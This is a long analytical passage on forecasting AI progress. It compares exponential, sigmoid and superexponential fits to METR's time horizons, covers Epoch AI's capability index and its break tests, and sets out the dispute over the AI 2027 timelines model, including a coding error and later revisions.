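All the trends so far assume exponential growth and disagree about its rate. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, question the form itself. In February 2026 they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

A sigmoid looks exponential at first, then straightens, and finally levels off at γ. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues argue that a plateau is plausible enough to consider alongside continued exponential growth, but they don't claim to have shown that progress is ending.

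METR had already considered logistic curves, and argues on its results page that they fit poorly because the data show no sign of slowing. It also argues that fitting a logistic curve to its early, exponential-looking part is unstable, since small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. But if the early part of the curve can't determine the ceiling, a good exponential fit can't rule out a plateau either.

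The comparison of errors is weaker than it looks because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. A 10% error is 18 minutes on a three-hour horizon but 0.2 seconds on GPT-2's two-second horizon, so the sigmoid fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. On METR's logarithmic scale, both errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair.

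Later models provide a better test of the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls around June 2025. METR's estimates for the leading models at that time were roughly 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 200. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the sample, had an estimate of 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its interval included 200. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% on the newer tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five hours. That is at the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and well below the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which starts at 8.5 hours. The simple sigmoid therefore failed within about three months of its publication.

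Ge and colleagues offer a second model, which has held up better. It treats an AI system's time horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, each following its own sigmoid. In this model, progress starts to slow in November 2024 for basic language models and in June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, exponential growth can come from a series of breakthroughs, each taking over as gains from the previous one run out, so it continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive.

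They prove a general result for a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic chart, each sigmoid adds a slope of one until its inflection point and almost nothing afterwards, so the product's slope falls in steps from k to zero. Such a product can never speed up on that chart, but METR's trend did. The version they fitted to the data can speed up because its reasoning component starts only with the first models trained for reasoning.

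This second model's projection stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026, so the strong results of that spring count equally against both. The two projections diverge only after that, when the old task set no longer gave reliable measurements. A saturated test can make progress appear to plateau while models are still improving, because they run out of tasks to fail. Newsroom America reports continued growth for November 2026, which is evidence against a general plateau that summer but does not rule out a later one.

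### Cleaner tasks than real work

Even a perfectly measured trend might be weak evidence of how well AI can do ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are contrived and its human sample is small and biased. The tasks all have automatic scoring and involve no other agents. Few have penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Lee adds that people in real workplaces are sometimes unsure what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

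METR acknowledges on its results page that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and it compares the horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do without background knowledge. That comparison comes from an experiment on changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon may therefore correspond to about an hour of work for an insider.

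METR replies that the growth rate carries over to other kinds of tasks even where the horizon lengths don't. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier half of these tasks than on the less messy half, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends there, though horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that ratio stays constant, visual computer use will reach any given horizon a fixed time after software does. A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings, or almost four years at seven months per doubling.

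These replies still rest on benchmarks, and recent evidence from real work is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents at OpenAI still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, five months after METR had estimated a leading model's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

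Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company data that the gap is also growing. It finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend would predict. The choice of success rate appears to matter. When OpenAI's success rates are put into METR's logistic formula, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months, which is close to METR's recent pace. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

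This rough calculation uses two data points per month, and the 80% figures are far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported. But it suggests that agents were getting better at long research tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at almost the same rate.

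## Epoch AI's tests for a change in the rate of progress

METR's trend depends on one collection of tasks, mostly in software, and by 2026 few of them were still too hard for the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines results from dozens of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, into one score per model. When a benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can take its place, so the index can track progress for years. Epoch AI has used it to test whether and when AI progress sped up.

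### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that each model has a single capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. σ is the S-shaped logistic function. METR uses the same function for its success curve, with task length in place of benchmark difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

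Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, would score 17%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 93%. A model one unit better than GPT-5 would score 99.9%, so this benchmark could barely distinguish it from even better models, and a harder benchmark would be needed to tell them apart.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that capability rises over time.

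The formula does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale is about 24 points on the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

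A single number works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. But some of the errors follow a pattern. Several of Anthropic's models do better than predicted on coding and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's tend to do the opposite.

### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. A similar test on METR's time horizon found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

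A line that is allowed to bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, which measure fit but add a penalty for each extra parameter. The bent line had the lower, and therefore better, score on both, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. It also scored better in about 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets on AIC and 80% on BIC. This is reasonable evidence against a single straight line, given only 17 data points. But both measures count the date of the bend as just one extra parameter, even though Epoch AI searched thousands of dates to find it. Econometric tests for a break require stronger evidence when the date is chosen this way.

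The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 units a year (about 8 points) to 0.689 (about 16 points). Because both tests use much the same benchmark scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be.

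Their paper also contains a conventional baseline projection, a single straight line through the records that rises 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval contains neither the rate before the break nor the rate after it. It covers only uncertainty about the slope of one line, although two lines fit the data better. If Ho and colleagues' conversion to time horizons holds, three years at the post-break rate would produce a horizon nearly five times as long as three years at the average rate would.

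The usual explanation for the speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The dates don't quite match, because OpenAI released the first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, after the 90% interval for the break had ended. The fitting method may partly explain the mismatch, because it requires the two halves of the line to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain, the line could not jump and would have to steepen before their release.

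Progress among non-reasoning models may also have sped up. In data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026, the best score among these models rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023 and by 11 points the year after that. Either progress sped up before reasoning models arrived, or GPT-4 was an unusually large leap and a slow year followed it. The early scores are too imprecise to show which, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 121 to 130.

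### How soon a test could notice

Both break tests used data from well over a year after the break. To find out how quickly their method could detect a change, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast. They generated benchmark scores for these models, estimated capabilities from the scores alone and looked for a bend. They counted a detection if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

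Detection took two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Larger accelerations were hardly any easier to detect.

The method often raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose a real acceleration has a one-in-ten chance of beginning in any given period, and the method never misses one. In 100 such periods, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 34 false ones, so less than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

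The method would also have missed the real break, because the measured speed-up was 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold. A lower threshold would have caught it but also produced more false alarms. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that real accelerations may be gradual, which a search for a single bend is not designed to find.

### Eight curves, tested on later models

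In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a broader test with four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two from more detailed results. One was an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the other came from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the number of years since the first observation.

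| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant for each kind of model |
| Piecewise line | One line, with or without a break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, p > 1 | Rises in a way that depends on p |
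| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models, so a flexible curve gained no advantage from fitting noise in the older data. It used expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each curve to the earliest models, predicting all the later ones, then adding one observation to the fitting data and repeating the process. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024.

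The main score was the root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight, over the six months after each window. Epoch AI chose the six-month period in advance as a compromise between looking far enough ahead to make a real forecast and working with a short record. It also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One filled in daily values between record-setting models so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

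Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that the label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. The curves can't show which change mattered most.

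Forecasters also could not have used the winning curve to anticipate the change, because in June 2024 OpenAI had not yet released any reasoning models to fit a line through. The test identifies the curve that predicts best once the change is under way, which helps with updating a forecast but not much with preparing for the next change.

On the WeirdML index, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained them for such tight limits. But the index included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

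### Similar fits, different futures

Epoch AI also checked whether the winning curve kept its lead when one observation was left out at a time, or a tenth of the data where it used daily values. It counted any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. On each of the three accelerating measures, several other faster-than-linear curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

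Results should be close over six months. Over a short enough period, any smooth curve is approximately a quadratic, which is set by its current level, its current pace and the rate at which that pace is changing. Curves that agree on all three differ only in terms that grow with the cube of time or faster, which are tiny at first but eventually dominate.

For example, suppose the best score is rising by 14 points a year and that this pace is itself increasing by 4 points a year every year. Three of the accelerating curves can match both figures exactly:

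quadratic gain = 14t + 2t²

exponential gain = 49 × (e^(2t/7) − 1)

hyperbolic gain = 686 / (7 − t) − 98

The table shows how many points each puts between today's score and the score at other dates, with a straight line for comparison.

| Curve | Two years ago | In six months | In three years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −28 | 7.0 | 42 | 70 |
| Quadratic | −20 | 7.5 | 60 | 120 |
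| Exponential | −21 | 7.5 | 66 | 155 |
| Hyperbolic | −22 | 7.5 | 74 | 245 |

Six months ahead, the three accelerating curves differ by less than a twentieth of a point. Two years back, they are within two points of one another, while the 90% interval for a single leading model's score is often three to six points wide. Five years ahead, the hyperbola is more than twice as high as the quadratic, and it becomes infinite two years after that. Accurate six-month forecasts are therefore almost no reason to trust one of these curves over another for a five-year forecast, so the choice has to rest on an argument about what drives progress.

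### The trend since the break

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated its separate ECI trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models had raised the record by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models, the last of which was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. Extending this line to 12 November gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.

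Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI's newsletter reported its score as 174 two days later. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was six points above the line, or about five months ahead of schedule, and at the edge of the interval. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it soon afterwards, so the high score is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

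It is harder to tell whether the pace has changed again. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by more than 11 points in five months, about twice the trend's pace. But no model in the September data had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, when the trend line had already reached 164.5, so someone measuring from June to August would have seen a stall. Even if the trend is right, about one new record in twenty should land above the interval by chance.

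The ECI scale also shifted during these months. Epoch AI refits all the scores together, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting it. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. By September these were 161.6 and 162.5. Claude Opus 5's rise of about two and a half points equals about two months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI added seven more benchmarks to the index that summer, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

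A larger revision came just before the record. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, says the index moved on 4 November to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates. The score of 174 and the line it beat therefore come from different versions of the scale. A fair test would require refitting the older models under the new method, extending the line from June and checking whether Fable 5.2 is still at the edge.

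### Whether the scale can show a change of pace

A more basic objection to all these tests is that a change in points per year shows a change in the rate of progress only if a point represents as much progress near the top of the scale as near the bottom. Nothing outside the statistical model guarantees that.

If every point below 127, roughly the record in April 2024, counted as 1.85 points, the best score would have risen by about 15.5 points a year throughout, with no break. The models' ranks and benchmark results would stay the same. Only the shape of the curve that connects capability to benchmark scores would change, and Ho and colleagues chose that shape largely for its simplicity.

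Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and describes equal gaps as equally "impressive" in theory. The index shares a weakness with IQ tests, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 100 to 115 because the designers spaced the scale that way. Nobody has shown that both steps represent the same increase in intelligence.

Benchmarks also depend on the models they measure. Researchers design new ones around tasks that current models do poorly on, and companies train their models to do well on popular ones. If companies began training harder on benchmark-like problems in 2024, both the ECI and METR's time horizon would have started rising faster, so their agreement would partly reflect a shared source of error.

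A contributor to the discussion in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to show a straight line. This may be a reason to prefer the ECI, but it can't resolve the objection, because it depends on the assumption that progress has a true rate.

The WeirdML result is a better reply because that index uses the same kind of logistic scale and rose in a straight line, so the formula doesn't produce an acceleration automatically. Some comparisons also depend only on the order of the models, so stretching the scale can't change them. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6, and no non-reasoning model reached that level until GPT-4.5 in late February 2025, more than five months later. This supports Epoch AI's finding of a sudden gain when reasoning models arrived, but not its finding of a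 faster pace afterwards, which still depends on the spacing of the points.

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by predicting when a model will pass a particular test, because that date does not depend on how the scale is spaced.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Even if the acceleration is real, Epoch AI cautions that it may not extend beyond programming and mathematics. The three measures that sped up concentrate on those fields, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can use such tasks for large-scale reinforcement learning. WeirdML complicates this explanation, because progress on it did not speed up even though a computer scores its problems too. Easy checking may matter only when companies also train for the conditions of the test.

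A single index can hide such differences. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. In its results, models have passed every human comparison group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. Its projected dates for models passing the top human groups are less certain, because four of the ten runs reached a different solution, which shifted the dates by months or years.

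For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks from its own work instead of benchmarks. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of what one employer expects of its staff.

This shows how well models did one organisation's work in one month. It doesn't show how fast they were improving, because models that fall short of an employee today may have been improving quickly, slowly or at a changing rate. Epoch AI could find out by giving the same tasks to leading models from before and after 2024, with graders who didn't know which model wrote each answer.

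## The AI 2027 timelines model and the dispute over its growth assumption

Epoch AI's comparison of curves did not settle how quickly AI progress is accelerating, but forecasting a date several years ahead requires choosing a curve. *AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The forecast behind it gave nearly half its weight to a curve that reaches infinity in under four years. In the scenario, an AI company automates its coding in early 2027, and AI that outperforms people at every mental task follows within about a year. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

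### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder" in house. They mean an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

The AI 2027 timelines model's simpler method, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until AI reaches the horizon the forecasters think a superhuman coder needs. It uses 80% horizons and counts a year as 2,000 hours of work.

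| Input | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | none |
| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Length of the first doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Change in each later doubling | 10% shorter, none or 10% longer | none |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
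| Lead of in-house models over released ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland's ten-year figure allows for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work. He gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, 45% to a constant doubling time and 10% to doublings that take longer each time. Jurkovic's probabilities were 40%, 50% and 10%. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an August interview with Filan, Lifland said he split his probabilities evenly between the first two because he thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he knew of little empirical support for this and many people disagreed.

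The other method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the point when AI systems reach roughly the best human's score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds time for whatever they would still lack. Lifland, who trusted this method more, allowed 18 months for longer tasks and about 24 more for six other gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

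Both methods are Monte Carlo simulations in which AI increasingly speeds up research. In Lifland's central estimate, algorithmic research starts at 1.1 times the speed it would have without AI and reaches 8.5 times that speed when the superhuman coder arrives. Even the "exponential" runs therefore accelerate in calendar time.

The time-horizon extension method gave Lifland a median of August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave December 2028, with a range that ended after 2050. When they allowed for factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2033.

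The scenario places its superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than any of these overall medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had a median of 2028 by publication. The team defended 2027 as roughly the most likely single year, which can fall well before the median when a distribution has a long late tail. Lifland also told Filan that the date was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that moving it by a year or two after that would have taken a lot of work. *AI 2027* therefore describes a fairly early outcome by its authors' own estimates, though its title is easy to mistake for their central forecast.

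### Doublings that shrink

With constant four-month doublings, an AI system with a 16-hour horizon reaches a working year in 28 months, after seven doublings. Now suppose that only the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so 3.6 months, then 3.24, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

months for n doublings = t₁ × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Here t₁ is the length of the first doubling and r is the ratio of each doubling to the previous one. With t₁ = 4 and r = 0.9, this is 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), and seven doublings take about 21 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. The horizon after t months is

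H = h₀ / (1 − t/40)^6.58

which becomes infinite at month 40 whatever the starting horizon h₀. A shorter starting horizon adds doublings, but they all have to fit into the same 40 months.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,048 hours | Months, constant doublings | Months, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 7 | 28 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 11 | 44 | 27 |
| 15 minutes | 13 | 52 | 30 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 49 | 195 | just under 40 |

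Starting almost four trillion times lower delays the curve with shrinking doubling times by 19 months. With Lifland and Jurkovic's first doubling time of 4.5 months, that curve reaches its limit after 45 months, or at about the start of 2029, without counting any speed-up from automated research.

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, made this property a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A Reddit user had rerun the published simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because about half the runs did not assume that each doubling takes less time than the last.

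The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) argues that the test changed the starting horizon but should also have changed the current doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a system with a much shorter horizon should also take much longer per doubling. In the example, a system that takes four months per doubling at a 16-hour horizon would have taken 6.1 months at a one-hour horizon. Starting from one hour with that doubling time, it would need about 42 months to reach a horizon of one working year, not 27.

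This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, because varying one input alone misleads when inputs are linked. It is less helpful for ordinary measurement error. Suppose METR had the current doubling time right but the true horizon was four hours instead of 16. A forecaster who kept the four-month doubling time would then need two more doublings, which would add eight months to the forecast if the doubling time stayed constant, but less than four if it kept shrinking. The AI Futures Project agrees that uncertainty about the starting horizon would have little effect on its result. That is expected when doubling times shrink, and it doesn't show that the forecast is robust.

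The blogger thezvi took a middle position in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, arguing that the nanosecond run showed something was wrong with the model. In thezvi's view, doubling times should start to shrink only once AI can handle tasks of at least several minutes. AI had already passed that point, so the fault mattered less for the published forecast.

### Why doublings might get shorter

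Lifland and Jurkovic gave four reasons for taking superexponential growth seriously, and titotal found none of them strong enough to support this particular curve.

One argument was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, this suggests that recent progress was slower than it looked. If older models sat unreleased for longer, the gaps between them and recent models were wider than the release dates imply. The AI Futures Project withdrew the argument.

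Another argument for the growth assumption was the faster trend METR had measured since 2024. A shift to a faster but constant pace would explain that trend equally well, as would a one-off gain from training models to work as agents. The AI Futures Project now agrees that the speed-up is weak evidence and relies on the two conceptual arguments.

The first of these concerns skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take a lot of new specialised knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction. Planning and error correction apply to every part of a long task, so improving them should help throughout. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are many tutorials for short tasks but few examples of year-long projects. An amateur might get through a week-long job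 by following tutorials, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience.

The other argument is that the horizon should eventually become infinite. If an AI system beats the best people at tasks of every length, there may be no length at which its success rate falls below 80%. The horizon can only become infinite at a finite amount of effective compute if at some point it grows faster than any exponential. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure that the horizon would become infinite, because METR measures absolute success and even a superhuman system might fail more often as tasks get longer. By December, the AI Futures Project considered an infinite horizon substantially more likely than a very large finite one.

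Even if that is right, it leaves the date almost entirely open. The horizon could grow exponentially for another decade and then shoot upwards. The AI Futures Project calls a late, sudden turn conceivable but expects a gradual one. Filan asked Lifland why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland replied that the method's biggest limitations are perhaps the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and the wide disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs.

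He has tried to set the ratio by introspection. Without looking at what his answers implied for the model, he estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others. He got a ratio of about 0.93 per doubling when he compared the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks, and about 0.7 when he compared one to four weeks with one to four years. No single fixed ratio fits both answers. At 0.9, an infinite horizon is always ten current doubling times away, but at 0.7 it is only 3.3. The AI Futures Project looked for a comparably simple formula that matched his intuitions better, found none, and kept the old one with a median ratio of 0.92.

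Lifland told Filan that he now puts the probability of superexponential growth at about 90%, up from 45%.

### Running the model backwards

A formula for AI progress should also give sensible values for the years before the forecast starts. titotal ran the April model backwards and found that its speed-up term gave a research speed of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI tools had made research slower than having none. The term also implied that research in 2025 was more than 60% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated a gain of only 3–30% from chatbots and coding assistants.

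The cause was a coding mistake. Lifland meant the extra speed to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5:

as coded: m = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ᶠ

as intended: m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ᶠ

Here m is the speed of algorithmic research and f is the fraction of the way from the start to the superhuman coder, with negative values for the past.

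| Fraction of the way (f) | As coded | As intended |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The published and corrected versions of the model agree at the start and end points, so checking the inputs would not have exposed the mistake. Between those points, the published version had research progressing much too fast. Correcting this made the median of the time-horizon method nine months later.

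titotal also compared the model's curves with METR's past measurements. Once the speed-ups were included, the median shrinking curve fitted them poorly and the constant one only loosely. After the correction, the shrinking curve fits the past much better and the constant curve fits its earliest points worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit is largely luck, since nobody had tested it before publication, and gives little weight to models as old as GPT-3. It also warns against relying on backward tests when the record is one short, noisy series.

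In thezvi's view, a poor fit to past data matters less because the model describes an acceleration that has yet to begin. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the past can't be used as evidence for the curve. Lifland accepts this, and told Filan that his belief in eventual superexponential growth hardly depends on past data, though he gives some weight to fitting it.

### What the authors changed

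Before titotal published, Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, largely in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The AI Futures Project later paid both critics $500. Lifland reported how much each revision moved the median of the time-horizon method:

| Revision | Change in median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later |
| Shrinking doublings more likely to begin at longer horizons | 5 months later |
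| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | 1 month later |

This change and some smaller revisions moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder to February 2029. Adding the coding correction moved it to November 2029, more than two years after the original August 2027. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

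The AI Futures Project also dropped the RE-Bench step. titotal had noticed that the simulation used dates each forecaster chose by judgement instead of the curve Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to RE-Bench scores. titotal also claimed that Lifland and Jurkovic had left out these dates, but withdrew the claim because they had listed them. The AI Futures Project largely agreed that the step had no point and blamed a lack of time.

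The AI Futures Project also apologised for a graph in *AI 2027* that showed an accelerating time horizon. Two of the scenario's authors had later cited new METR results as consistent with the graph. Its curve did not come from the simulation, and its caption said each doubling took 15% less time than the last, rather than the model's 10%. The AI Futures Project says the model's own central curve was lower in 2025, so the new results would have compared even more favourably with it.

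titotal argued that a model with nine or more parameters is too complex for 11 data points. The AI Futures Project defended the complexity, replying that with a simpler model it would have to adjust for the same influences by intuition, and nobody could inspect those adjustments.

### Varying the inputs and varying the curve

On paper, the April forecast allowed for a great deal of uncertainty, as Lifland's range for the horizon needed spans a factor of more than 10,000. The effect of that range on the forecast date depends on the growth curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and no research speed-up, AI's time horizon grows from 15 minutes to one month in 42 months, and to 1,200 years in 104 months, if the doubling time stays constant. If the doubling time shrinks, the same horizons take 28 and 41 months to reach, which narrows the spread in dates from about five years to about one.

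titotal drew six curves that each fit METR's data if one accepts some argument for ignoring certain points. They endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
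| Gently accelerating | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off | never | never |

Although the two targets differ by a factor of about 80, changing the target moves the date by at most four years, while changing the curve can move it from 2026 to never. The AI Futures Project said it liked and agreed with this part of the critique.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave weight to three kinds of growth, a mixture that thezvi reads as their way of representing uncertainty in general. But this was a limited test of the choice of curve, because all the accelerating runs used the same formula with the same 10% shrinkage, and the weights were judgements with no range around them. With the published 10%, AI reaches Lifland's target in 37 months. With 5% it takes 51 months, and with 15% it takes 28.

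The May revision gave the shrinkage a range, and the median moved by only a month. This is limited reassurance, because faster and slower draws largely cancel in the median even when they widen the range of forecasts. The larger shifts all came from correcting the speed-up formula, adding diminishing returns and delaying the start of the shrinkage. These changed how the model worked, so resampling its original inputs could not have produced the same shifts.

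New data will be slow to show which curve is right, and much of the time to prepare will have passed before it does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI 2027 team, put the pace of events at about 70–90% of what the scenario had predicted. After 14 months, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 3.1 doublings and a shrinking one gives 3.5, a difference within the scatter of a single measurement. After 36 months, the constant doubling time gives 8 doublings and the shrinking one about 15.

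### Whether to act on such a model

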